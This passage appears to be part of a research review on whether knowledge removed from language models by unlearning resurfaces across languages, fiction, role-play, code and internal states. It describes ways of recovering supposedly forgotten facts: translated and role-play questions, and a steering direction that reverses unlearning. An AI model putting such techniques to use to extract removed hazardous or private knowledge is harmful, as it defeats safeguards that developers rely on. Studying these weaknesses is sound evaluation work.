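A model can switch languages for a single word. In an example from *μ²-Bench*, a model's correct answer to an English question included the word "wolves". After unlearning, its most likely next word at that point was "lobos", Spanish for "wolves", although the rest of the reply was in English. The model had neither learned nor unlearned the fact in English. A test that looked for "wolves" would have counted the fact as forgotten.

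### Following one fact across languages

Separate accuracy averages for each language don't show whether a model knows the same facts in each. If a model answers half the questions correctly in English and half in Russian, it may know the same half of the facts in both languages, or a different half in each, in which case someone who asks in both can still recover every fact. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures that track each fact across languages.

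The Knowledge Separability Score is based on the share of languages in which the model fails to give each fact. The score is the chance that this share is higher for a randomly chosen fact from the forget set than for a randomly chosen fact the model should keep, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means unlearning has not singled out the right facts, and 1 means it has separated the two groups perfectly.

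Hwang and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then used NPO to remove some of those facts in the same eight. They also tested the model in Afrikaans and Spanish. When they removed 1% of the facts, the score for singling out the right ones was 0.91 in the trained languages and 0.66 in the other two. When they removed 5%, the scores were 0.59 and 0.56, so unlearning had hardly singled out the right facts in either group of languages.

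An unlearning method can score high even if it also makes the model forget many facts it should keep. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, scored 0.90 in the trained languages when 1% of the facts were meant to be forgotten. But the forget set is so small that if the model wrongly loses even a few percent of the other facts, they outnumber the facts it was meant to forget. Hwang and colleagues therefore report a stricter version of the score, based on how many of the most thoroughly forgotten facts were meant to be forgotten. By that measure, pruning scored 0.08 and NPO 0.48.

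The Knowledge Persistence Score is the share of facts answered wrongly in one language that the model still answers correctly in another. With 1% of the facts unlearned through NPO, the score averaged 15% between trained languages and 10% from a trained language to Afrikaans or Spanish. With 3% unlearned, the averages were 37% and 12%.

The score depends heavily on the starting language. When the model failed on a fact in English, it still succeeded in another trained language 7% to 17% of the time. When it failed in Tamil, the range was 17% to 44%. A likely reason is that the model is better at English, so failing there is better evidence that it has lost the fact. These models had unlearned the facts in all eight languages, so the result doesn't show that an English test is enough after English-only unlearning.

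The model had never learned the facts in Afrikaans or Spanish, and it could probably recall fewer of them in those languages to start with. Unlike residual access, the Knowledge Persistence Score doesn't correct for this, so the lower scores in those two languages don't show that forgetting worked better there.

### Translation as a task

None of these studies asks an unlearned model to translate a text about the subject it was meant to forget. They use translation only to prepare their questions, answers and training texts, and another program or a person does the translating. Their results may not apply to translation by the unlearned model itself, because the model has to recall a forgotten author's genre to answer a Hindi question about it, but only has to know the words to translate a sentence that states it.

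A correct translation would not be evidence that the model remembers the fact, since a reference model could produce it too. A bad translation could be a sign of over-forgetting if the model translated the passage well before unlearning and still translates other passages well. Shao and colleagues found damage in untrained languages, which makes this a real possibility, but they measured it with questions rather than translations.

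### Does pretrained knowledge behave the same way?

Nearly all the figures above concern facts that researchers taught a model shortly before removing them. Even the hurricanes, which are real, were new to the model. Knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

Farashah and colleagues tested pretrained content directly and got a very different result than for invented authors. They used multiple-choice questions about national stereotypes, such as which of several nationalities a "wealthy" person has, with "Unknown" as an option. After unlearning in English, the model chose the stereotype much less often in all ten languages. NPO gave similar results to their main method.

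This might suggest that pretrained associations are easier to remove across languages, but the two experiments differed in other ways. In the stereotype experiment, the researchers also trained the model to answer "Unknown". It could have learned a general habit of choosing that option, which would carry over to other languages even if the stereotypes themselves hadn't changed. Without a safeguard the researchers added, the model also tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions, which makes this explanation more plausible. The model was also more biased in some languages than in others before this training, so the size of the effect is hard to compare between languages.

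Other evidence on pretrained knowledge is mixed. Bronec and Helcl (2026) note in *Thesis Proposal* that English-only unlearning carried over weakly to other languages in Choi and colleagues' work, which used translated web articles and questions about real-world facts. When Doshi and Stickland translated hazardous-knowledge questions into Farsi, their model mainly became more willing to answer. Peleg and colleagues found that French and Spanish questions about the Challenger disaster added little to what English questions had already revealed.

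The number of languages in which a model learned a fact may explain some of these differences. A well-known fact probably appears in the pretraining text in many languages, so it is more like the facts that Skow and colleagues taught in six languages than those they taught in one. If so, the 72% to 88% left after unlearning in a single language is a better guide for famous people and events than the 18%. A fact that appears only on a few English web pages would be closer to those taught in one language. But the comparison is loose, because pretraining texts don't repeat the same questions and answers in every language, and the models in these experiments were small, with at most 12 billion weights.

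Bronec and Helcl argue that studies in this area are hard to compare because they use different datasets and metrics. They plan a benchmark that combines real-world facts and invented personal data in the same languages. It would start with 1,000 examples per language in a small group of languages, including Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. They could then compare Czech and Slovak, which are closely related, with Greek, which uses a different script.

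## Does it resurface in fiction and retold narratives?

Fiction in an unlearning study can be either the material a model is meant to forget, as with the Harry Potter books, or the setting in which researchers test whether a forgotten fact resurfaces. Suppose a model has unlearned that the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and someone asks it for a story about an engineer watching the launch. If the shuttle in the story breaks apart at 73 seconds, the fact has resurfaced. Most published work uses fiction only as the material to be forgotten, so it doesn't show whether facts about the real world resurface in stories.

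### Forgetting a story

To test whether models can unlearn fiction, researchers often use stories written for the purpose. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) includes 393 short stories written by the model Mixtral 8x7B. Its organisers avoided Harry Potter because models also learn about the books from Wikipedia and social media, and unlearning the books alone may not remove that knowledge.

Famous fiction may also be easier to forget than real subjects. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Value of Not Knowing* that Eldan and Russinovich doubted their method would extend to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive terms. "Quidditch" belongs to one fictional world, but forgetting Albert Einstein would also affect lists of Nobel Prize winners and the history of the Manhattan Project. When D'Ambrosio and colleagues tried standard unlearning on real subjects in preliminary trials,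 the models tended to refuse or become incoherent.

Shah and colleagues used the same tests for facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. After unlearning with the *Who's Harry Potter?* method, models still recalled 14.8% of the facts about Harry Potter and 30.8% of those about senators. After gradient ascent, the figures were 13.1% and 20.0%. This fits the idea that fiction is easier to unlearn, but the averages don't adjust for how many facts about each subject the models recalled before unlearning.

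*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports that computer-generated textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. This may be because textbooks state facts outright, as test questions do, while novels scatter them through dialogue and action.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Personas*, tried to remove a character's manner as well as the facts about it. They trained models to play 15 roles, then to forget two of them, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results from 0 to 10. Llama-3-8B scored 7.42 for knowledge on the two roles before any role training, and one version scored 7.99 afterwards. Gradient ascent cut the score to zero, far below that of the model without role training. It also cut the score to zero on the 13 roles the model was meant to keep, so the model could no longer play any of the 15 roles.

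### Two political narratives

Among unlearning studies, *Between Suppression and Collapse* (Makovska and Fletcher, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of setting. Makovska and Fletcher tried to stop models from presenting two narratives as credible explanations, both of which fact-checkers have traced in disinformation. One is that NATO's expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the other is that the United States exploits Taiwan and will abandon it when convenient.

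The researchers used four models with roughly 12 billion weights each, in up to four languages (English, Ukrainian, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese). For each model and language, they asked the original model direct questions, and an annotator picked out the answers that endorsed the narrative. They used these answers as the forget set for gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and a version of gradient ascent with extra training to preserve other behaviour.

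They then tested the models with three kinds of prompt that name the real countries. A direct prompt asks why NATO expansion forced Russia to invade. An attributed prompt says that some commentators make this claim and asks for the commentators' reasoning. A contrastive prompt asks the model to compare the claim with the explanation that Russia chose to invade. Suppression is the share of the original reproductions that disappeared. The before and after columns below are calculated from the reported suppression and drop in reproduction.

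| Narrative | Prompt | Reproduced before | Reproduced after | Suppression | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Direct | 66% | 17% | 0.74 | 13.6% |
| NATO | Attributed | 69% | 23% | 0.66 | 12.4% |
| NATO | Contrastive | 44% | 13% | 0.70 | 8.1% |
| Taiwan | Direct | 57% | 13% | 0.77 | 3.5% |
| Taiwan | Attributed | 55% | 18% | 0.68 | 1.5% |
| Taiwan | Contrastive | 29% | 12% | 0.58 | 2.0% |

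Although the training used only answers to direct prompts, most of the effect carried over to the other two kinds of prompt. Suppression was weakest on contrastive prompts about Taiwan, but the models had reproduced the narrative less often on these prompts even before unlearning. Afterwards, they reproduced it about as rarely on these prompts as on direct ones.

The results varied a lot between models and languages. Qwen-14B originally reproduced the Taiwan narrative in 45 of 150 answers in simplified Chinese, and each of the four methods cut that to four or fewer. In traditional Chinese, all four raised the count from 64 to between 88 and 103. Makovska and Fletcher had trained the model separately for each script, so the increase doesn't mean that forgetting failed to carry over from one script to the other.

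All these prompts state the narrative, so a model can repeat it without remembering it. The study therefore measures whether a model lends the narrative credibility, not whether it can recall a forgotten fact. On attributed prompts, some of the apparent success may be over-forgetting. When asked in Ukrainian to summarise the view that NATO expansion caused the war, one unlearned model replied that the war was "the result of Russian aggression, not NATO expansion". This reply avoids endorsing the narrative but doesn't summarise the view. A historian or a fact-checker would need a model that can describe a claim without endorsing it.

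### The suppression-collapse score

To avoid mistaking broken output for success, Makovska and Fletcher combine suppression with the share of broken answers in a single score:

SCE = s × (1 − g)²

Here s is suppression and g is the share of answers that are empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. In their example, a model reproduces a narrative in 40 of 50 answers before unlearning. Afterwards, ten usable answers still reproduce it and five others are unusable. So s is 30/40, or 0.75, and g is 5/50, or 0.10. The score is 0.75 × 0.9², or 0.608. With 20 unusable answers instead of five, it would be 0.27.

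Broken answers still get a little credit, because they no longer reproduce the narrative and so count towards suppression, but the penalty limits it. If unlearning only broke answers at random, the score would peak at 0.15, when a third of the answers were broken.

The score doesn't measure damage to other knowledge. TAIDE-Gemma got a perfect 1.000 on the Taiwan narrative in English, with no reproductions and no broken answers. Its accuracy on part of MMLU fell by only 1.3 percentage points, but its perplexity on answers it was meant to keep rose from about 1.9 to 220. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the model went from giving those answers a high probability to giving them a very low one.

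### How reliable are the figures?

An automatic classifier labelled answers by whether they reproduced a narrative. Makovska and Fletcher checked it against 381 answers that one annotator had labelled by hand. The classifier found 75.5% of the reproductions, and 74.0% of the answers it flagged were reproductions. Flagging answers at random would have given about 67% on the second measure, because 67% of the 381 answers were reproductions. The classifier flagged 68 of the 124 answers that the annotator hadn't counted as reproductions. Most of these mentioned the narrative as one possible explanation, so the classifier is better at detecting whether an answer gives the narrative some credit than whether the narrative dominates.

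The drops in the table are probably too large to come from labelling errors alone. But the hand-labelled answers were all the original models' responses to direct prompts. Unlearned models often write differently, and the classifier may make different mistakes on their answers, or on answers to attributed and contrastive prompts.

How the researchers chose which version of each model to report also favours good results. They saved a version every ten training steps, up to step 260, and chose one partly by its suppression-collapse score on 15 answers. They then tested it on 150 answers, including those 15. The larger test corrects for much, but not all, of the luck in the selection. When they report each method separately across 13 combinations of model and language, suppression on direct prompts ranges from 0.53 to 0.69 for NATO and from 0.57 to 0.69 for Taiwan, below the 0.74 and 0.77 in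 the table.

### When the countries become A, B and C

Makovska and Fletcher also used abstract prompts, which replace the real actors with labels. In one, alliance A expands near B, B then attacks C, and the model must give the cause. The model can answer in the same abstract terms or name the real actors. The researchers counted an answer as recovering the actors only if it named all of them and reproduced the narrative.

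This was rare, but it became more common after unlearning. The count rose from 0 to 43 of 27,720 answers for the NATO narrative and from 40 to 68 for Taiwan, which is only about one answer in 400. The researchers conclude that the models still associate the abstract pattern with the real actors.

That is plausible, but naming the actors is weak evidence that forgotten knowledge has resurfaced. The forget set contained endorsements of a narrative, and nobody had tried to make the models forget that Russia invaded Ukraine. A reference model that had never seen the narrative could still identify the war from the description.

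The increase is harder to explain. Unlearning may have made the models more inclined to fill in missing details. When asked what had forced State B into conflict with State C, the original Gemma asked for more context. After unlearning, it answered that State C had refused to let State B search its ambassador's premises, which has nothing to do with the NATO narrative. This is only one example, but it suggests that a more specific answer doesn't have to come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

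### Role play and story continuation

The role-play prompts in RWKU, an earlier benchmark from 2024, sound closer to fiction. They ask a model to answer as an expert, a historian or a scientist, but they still ask for the fact directly. Jin and colleagues score the answers by word overlap, and they don't list role play among the four most effective of their nine kinds of adversarial prompt.

Their main results combine all nine kinds. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B kept 41% of its original overlap on plain questions and 60% on the adversarial prompts. With NPO, the figures were 27% and 32%. Some of the difference comes from multiple-choice and reversed questions, which were among the most effective, so these averages don't isolate the effect of role play.

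Shah and colleagues tested a similar change of wording, with questions that address the model as someone in authority, such as a Hogwarts records official. Averaged over their four models, this raised recall after gradient ascent from 11% to 28% for Harry Potter and from 13% to 25% for senators. With the *Who's Harry Potter?* method, recall rose less, from 17% to 20% for Harry Potter and from 20% to 26% for senators. But the word "Hogwarts" is itself a clue, and these figures don't show how much the same wording would help a model that had forgotten nothing. The increase after gradient ascent is also puzzling, because the authority wording had the highest average entanglement score, and in their experiment with rewritten questions, raising that score had lowered recall after gradient ascent.

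Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, asked models to continue or rewrite stories, but these requests were part of what the models were meant to forget. For 30 popular books, the forget set had 477 requests for continuations and new endings. The retain set had 1,113 requests for such things as reviews, recommendations and basic information. This division follows US copyright law, which gives authors the exclusive right to prepare works based on their books but allows criticism and commentary as fair use.

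After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B failed on 99.6% of the requests it was meant to forget, but it handled only 2.8% of those it was meant to keep. With MemFlex, a method Tian and colleagues developed that changes only selected parts of the model, the figures were 100% and 80.2%. An answer counts as forgotten if it no longer matches the original, so gibberish also counts as forgotten. In one case, the MemFlex model responded to a request for a new ending by repeating the word "possibly".

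These results show that training can stop a model from continuing a story when the training data includes requests to do so. They don't show whether a fact unlearned through ordinary questions would stay forgotten when the model writes fiction.

### Stories that need a forgotten fact

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked an unlearned model to write a story that depends on a forgotten real-world fact. Peleg and colleagues tried role-play and riddle questions, which are closer to fiction than most tests, but they were still asking the model for the answer.

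A story would also be harder to grade than an answer to a question. If the engineer watching the Challenger launch counts to 60, the wrong number could reflect forgetting or a change made for the story. Even the model before unlearning might leave the number out, so a missing or wrong detail would be weak evidence of forgetting on its own.

The best evidence on whether models hold back information in fiction comes from a study that didn't involve unlearning. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on 480 scenes in which they play a character who can't know a certain fact. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. The character doesn't understand Spanish, but the whole conversation is in the model's prompt.

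To measure guessing, Zhang wrote a second version of each scene with a different hidden fact. The score is the percentage of answers that use the original scene's fact minus the percentage that use the second version's. Across 11 models with openly available weights, the score averaged 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. When asked directly, most of the models correctly identified what the character could perceive. One model's character claimed not to understand a word, then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." Having the models write the line as the scene's author, instead of speaking as the character, reduced the leaks only slightly.

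Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked. But whether a model leaked could depend on small details of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information.

A model with suppressed knowledge is in a partly similar position, because it holds information it has learned not to give. But in these scenes the fact is in the prompt, while an unlearned model would have to retrieve it from its weights. Fiction could therefore weaken an instruction to keep a secret without weakening unlearning.

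## Does it resurface in code and other tasks?

Writing a program that lists Harry Potter's friends requires the same knowledge as answering a question about them, but is a different task. Little research has directly tested whether a fact forgotten in one task is also forgotten in another. Researchers have mostly made models forget how to do a task, or pieces of code, and then looked at what else changed.

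### Training on random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, ran the main early experiment on forgetting across tasks. They used 21 multiple-choice tasks (they name 19) in areas such as common sense, science, reading, mathematics and grammar, and reduced every question to two options. For each task, they trained Llama-2-7B on up to 1,000 questions with the right answers. They then retrained it on the same questions, picking the "correct" option at random on every pass. Because the labels were random, the model could only learn to guess, and it did so on those questions. They then tested it on new questions from the same task and on the other tasks.

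They measured the result with a forget ratio:

F = (a_before − a_after) / (a_before − ½)

Here a_before is the accuracy after training on the right answers, a_after is the accuracy after training on random ones, and ½ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model ends up at 55%. If it started at 95%, F is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so the model has forgotten nearly everything. If it started at 56%, F is 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. The forget ratio is the same as 1 − R, with accuracy in place of likelihood and guessing in place of the reference model. Guessing is a stricter standard than the reference model here because Llama could already do some of these tasks before the experiment, so a ratio of 1 can mean that it lost more than the extra training had taught it.

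The table gives accuracy on new questions from the same task after training on 100 or 1,000 questions with random answers.

| Task | What it asks | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | Easier science questions | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder science questions | 66% | 50% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 71% | 69% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77% | 50% |
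| RTE | Whether one statement follows from another | 57% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one statement follows from another | 61% | 79% |

With 1,000 questions, accuracy fell to 50% on eight of the 19 named tasks and stayed at 69% or above on another eight. The researchers stopped training as soon as test accuracy dropped below 50%, so even a brief dip would look like complete forgetting. The eight low scores are therefore less certain than the eight high ones, which stayed high through as many as 100 passes.

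Zhang and colleagues looked for what separates the two groups. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since the model forgot the harder science questions and kept the easier ones. They also ruled out the number of training questions as the main cause, although it clearly mattered for some tasks, such as BoolQ. Forgetting spread somewhat further when the model had been less confident in the right answers, and when a task's questions produced similar internal states in the model. Mostly the same tasks resisted forgetting when they trained on wrong answers instead of random ones, and when they used two other models, GPT-J and GPT-2.

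Forgetting may fail to generalise across science questions simply because two such questions may depend on unrelated facts, and unlearning one fact need not remove the other. By contrast, two questions that test whether one statement follows from another draw on the same skill. Some apparent failures to generalise may therefore be what a developer would want.

### The task tested mattered more than the task unlearned

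After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions accurately but started guessing on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Across tasks, the forget ratio depended much more on which task the researchers tested than on which one they had tried to remove. Many tasks had a higher ratio after random training on a different task than after random training on their own. Common-sense tasks were among the hardest to forget, yet random training on them was among the most effective at disrupting other tasks.

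The model may learn a general habit of guessing, which takes over more easily in some tasks than in others. But the pattern could also come from how the researchers calculated the ratio. They don't say whether they also trained the model on the right answers for the second task first. If they didn't, the model would start below the starting accuracy the ratio assumes, and the shortfall would count as forgetting. The shortfall would be largest for tasks that Llama does badly without training, whichever task it was unlearning. The results for new questions from the same task don't have this problem.

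Zhang and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. The probes were about as accurate after the random training as before it, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become guesses. They were about as accurate on the original Llama, so the information they used probably came from pretraining. The random training had changed how the model used that information but had not removed it.

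Later studies of skills had more mixed results. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes attempts to remove a model's ability to answer questions in one language at a time. With one of its two methods, removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged at least one other language, while removing English, Spanish or Hindi was more selective. The second method did less damage to the other languages. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025), by contrast, making a model forget one set of questions usually improved how well it learned another.

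Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, tried to remove a model's coding skill while keeping its mathematics. Earlier work had found that the two skills use overlapping parts of a model, which makes them hard to separate. They had Llama-3-8B write its own solutions to programming problems and, much as in the task-vector method, subtracted the effect of training on those solutions from the model's weights. They then trained it on mathematics problems to repair the damage, and subtracted once more. The share of programming problems the model solved fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, but its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K also fell, from 74.4% to 65.1%, despite the mathematics training. With RMU, the model scored 74.6% on GSM8K but could still solve 20.6% of the programming problems. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still explain in words how to solve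 a problem it could no longer program.

### Removing code from a model

Other studies remove particular pieces of code from a model. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) targeted copyrighted files, insecure programming patterns and outdated commands. To test the removal of copyrighted files, they trained CodeLlama-7B to memorise 100 files and then made it unlearn them. They then gave it the first half of each file and measured how closely its continuation matched the real second half. Four existing methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, reached about 90% on the study's forgetting score, but the model lost more than 60% of its general coding ability. Some of the unlearned models refused to write code or just repeated line breaks.

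Their own method, PROD, trains the model towards an altered version of its original predictions, in which the unwanted token has zero probability and the most likely alternatives share the probability it had. It preserved much more coding ability. In another test, with openings of various lengths, the similarity between the model's output and the forgotten files was about 0.05 with PROD and above 0.3 with every other method. The researchers included only models that had kept at least 60% of their coding ability, so PROD's low figure is less likely to be due to broken output.

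This test measures copying, which suits copyright because the law protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A model could pass the test and still accurately describe what a forgotten file does.

In *When Forgetting Builds Reliability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They trained models on 1,000 pairs of English design descriptions and Verilog code, then made them unlearn 100, 200 or 300 of the pairs. Their method leaves the language's basic keywords out of the unlearning so that the model doesn't forget how to write valid Verilog. After unlearning 300 pairs, CodeLlama-7B wrote working code for 44% of the test problems, down from 49%. With two other unlearning methods, gradient ascent and SimNPO, the figure fell to 3% and 1%. Their method did less well on Llama-3-8B, where the figure fell from 53% to 24%.

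The test and the forget set both pair English prompts with Verilog answers, so the model is tested on the same task it was trained to forget. The results therefore don't show whether forgetting carries over from prose to code.

The most careful test of new contexts is in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026). Software libraries sometimes replace commands, such as `torch.norm` with `torch.linalg.norm`, but models keep suggesting the old ones. The researchers collected unfinished functions from real projects and kept those for which the original model used an outdated command in at least one of five attempts. They used half of these for unlearning and the other half for testing. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder used the outdated command and its score on HumanEval, a general programming test, both as percentages.

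| Method | Outdated command, trained functions | Outdated command, new functions | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 33.9 | 51.8 |
| GradDiff | 5.4 | 5.1 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 12.9 | 53.0 |
| SimNPO | 1.6 | 1.4 | 41.5 |
| Random labels | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

Every method worked as well on new functions as on the ones used for unlearning. This means the forgetting did not depend on the exact code around a command. But the model had to write the same command in both cases, so it may only have learned to avoid those tokens.

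Random labels affected nearly everything here, including the model's ability to program at all. This is almost the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found, since in many of their tasks training on random answers did not affect new questions. But the two kinds of training differ. A model trained to pick the wrong one of two sensible options still writes sensible text, whereas Liu and colleagues trained theirs to continue code with unrelated material.

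Unlearning has repeatedly damaged general coding ability in this research. *UNBIND* (2026), which compares a new method with fourteen others, found that when several of them reduced copying, they also made models substantially worse at unrelated programming tasks.

### From prose to programs

All these studies remove knowledge of code from a model and then look for it in code. None removes a fact that the model learned from prose and then checks whether the model still uses that fact in a program. One search for papers published since June 2025 found six on unlearning and code, all about removing code or coding skill. A direct test may well exist that this search missed. WMDP involves the opposite change, from code to prose, since some of the material to be forgotten is code and the test consists of written questions.

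The results on question forms suggest why an unlearned fact might resurface in code. The RMU model that Peleg and colleagues tested reacted to the word "Challenger" but not to "challenger", and programmers usually write variable names in lower case. A model like that might not react to the unlearned subject when it appears in a program. But the figure of 73 seconds is written the same way in a program as in a sentence, so a method that makes those digits less likely could work in both. There is no direct evidence for either prediction.

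### Learning that crosses formats

There is better evidence that models can learn something in one format and use it in another. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between a known city and "City 50337". None of the statements identified City 50337, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When asked to name the city, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also often choose a typical local food.

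In another of their experiments, the researchers gave random six-letter names to 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by three and rounding down. Each training example was a short Python program that applied one function to a number, and the model had to predict the output, such as 6 for an input of 19. When the researchers then asked what a function did, the model could often write a correct Python definition, although it had never seen one during this training. It did well on most of the simple functions but struggled with more complicated ones.

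A third experiment trained models on Python programs that flipped a biased coin, showing them one result at a time, and then asked them in an ordinary question how likely the coin was to land heads. Their answers were not very accurate, but they reflected the bias. In 22 of 24 cases, the researchers could tell whether a model had trained on a 70% coin or an 80% coin from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

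If models can turn scattered numbers into the name of a city or a line of code, they can probably use a fact from an encyclopedia article in a program. But the experiments were artificial, with about 5,000 examples for each mystery city and 96,000 for the functions. Format still made a difference, and the researchers wrote most of the training data as Python because that had worked better in early trials. The results also varied a lot with the wording of the prompt, and Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do the same with realistic dangerous knowledge. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so newer models may be more reliable.

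These experiments make it plausible that a fact is available in code before unlearning, but they involved no unlearning, so they do not prove that forgetting fails to carry over from one format to another. Whether the fact remains available in code after unlearning depends on whether the method weakens the stored association or only changes how the model responds to prose prompts.

The evidence from other settings is mixed. When Skow and colleagues taught models facts in one language, forgetting with SimNPO largely spread to other languages, just as the learning had. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that in some tasks, training on right answers improved the model's performance on new questions, but training on random answers to the same questions did not undo the improvement.

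## What do the model's internal states show?

Researchers can't test every prompt that might bring out an unlearned fact, so some examine the model's internal states instead. Many of these prompts probably trigger some of the same intermediate steps in the model, so a researcher who finds the fact in those steps doesn't need to guess which prompt would bring it out.

### Reading a model's internal states

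A language model processes text in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Its internal state after each layer is a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which the next layer adjusts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

To train a linear probe, researchers take a set of texts with known labels, such as "true" and "false", run them through the model and record the states at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. Training adjusts the weights to get as many labels right as possible. If the probe then does better than chance on new texts, the states contain information about the label.

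The logit lens is a method that needs no training. Researchers take the state from an intermediate layer and convert it into next-word probabilities, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. This gives a rough guess at what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. If the right answer becomes likely in layer 20 and unlikely again by layer 32, the later layers may be suppressing it.

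Researchers can also give the same question to the original and the unlearned model and compare their internal states layer by layer. They treat the two states at each layer as arrows a and b and calculate the cosine similarity, (a·b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlearning has changed the model's processing most in the layers where the similarity is lowest.

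### Forgetting in five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of comparison with tests of the models' answers. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught its facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and made the models unlearn two of the 200 authors. Their main unlearning method was DPO, which teaches a model to refuse. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human annotators agreed with it 89% of the time. Word overlap, the measure used in many of the studies above, matched the annotators' judgments only 62% to 68% of the time in the three languages checked.

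The table shows the scores (as percentages) of models that learned the facts in English and then unlearned them in English.

| Model | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen, after | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma, before | 97 | 12 | 86 | 47 | 31 |
| Gemma, after | 3 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

Qwen's low scores in the other four languages after unlearning are weak evidence of what unlearning did, because it could hardly answer in those languages before. Gemma is more informative because it scored 86% in German before unlearning, without having seen the facts in German. Unlearning in English removed most of that. But the Gemma figures come from single runs with about 40 questions, and some are strange. When one Gemma model that had learned the facts in Turkish unlearned them in Russian, its German score rose from 18%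 to 48%.

Models that had learned the facts in all five languages had room for their scores to fall in each. Unlearning in English lowered Qwen's score by 88 percentage points in English, 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese. Gemma's drops followed the same order. Qwen's scores for other authors fell by three points or less, so the drops weren't caused by general damage to the model.

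Xiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spreads best between languages that share a script or a family. As in Skow and colleagues' Hindi tests, the author's name could explain the effect of script, because the name keeps the same letters in English, German and Turkish but would normally be respelled in Russian and Chinese. That would fit the finding that forgetting was stronger in Turkish than in Russian, even though Russian is more closely related to English.

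The researchers suggest a different explanation: questions in two languages lead to similar internal states, even when the model can turn those states into an answer in only one of the languages. They base this on a Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish. It scored only 11% in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score from 99% to 44%. To test the explanation, they asked questions in one language and told the model to answer in the language it had been taught in. For a model taught in English, this raised the score on German questions by 61 points, so the model had evidently understood the questions but couldn't produce the answers in German. Across language pairs, the size of this gain had a correlation of 0.50 with how strongly forgetting spread.

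### Early layers and late layers

Xiang and colleagues then compared Qwen's internal states at the last token of each question before and after unlearning. The states hardly changed in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. Chinese was an exception, with a clear shift in the middle layers as well. The researchers think the general pattern suggests that unlearning changes how the model expresses a fact and leaves the fact itself largely in place.

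This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that high similarity doesn't show that the model is retrieving the same fact, because the states for two unrelated questions are also very similar. Later layers would also diverge somewhat if unlearning had changed every layer equally, because each layer works on the output of the previous one and small changes add up. And since DPO trains a model to refuse, one would expect it to cause a change close to the output.

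The researchers also found that the unlearned model's states did not return to those of the original Qwen, which had never learned any of the facts. But the original is the wrong standard, because a reference model would have learned about the other 198 authors, so its states would differ from the original's too.

### Undoing the suppression

Xiang and colleagues found much stronger evidence in a further experiment. They made a copy of the taught model unlearn a different group of authors. They then measured how the copy's internal states differed from the taught model's on the same English questions, and averaged the differences at each layer. The result was a direction representing the effect of unlearning in general. They shifted the first unlearned model's states the opposite way while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten.

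Qwen recovered just over half of the performance it had lost in English, and Gemma recovered about 90%. The direction came only from English questions, but it also restored some of the answers in the other languages. A direction taken from Chinese questions also worked, with recovery scores for Qwen ranging from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. The effect also extended beyond refusals. On Gemma, the best scores ranged from 42% to 81% after gradient ascent and from 51% to 69% after NPO.

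The researchers calculated the direction without any questions about the forgotten authors, so it can't have supplied the answers. They also tried random directions of the same size, which brought back much less. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights, and the model could use it.

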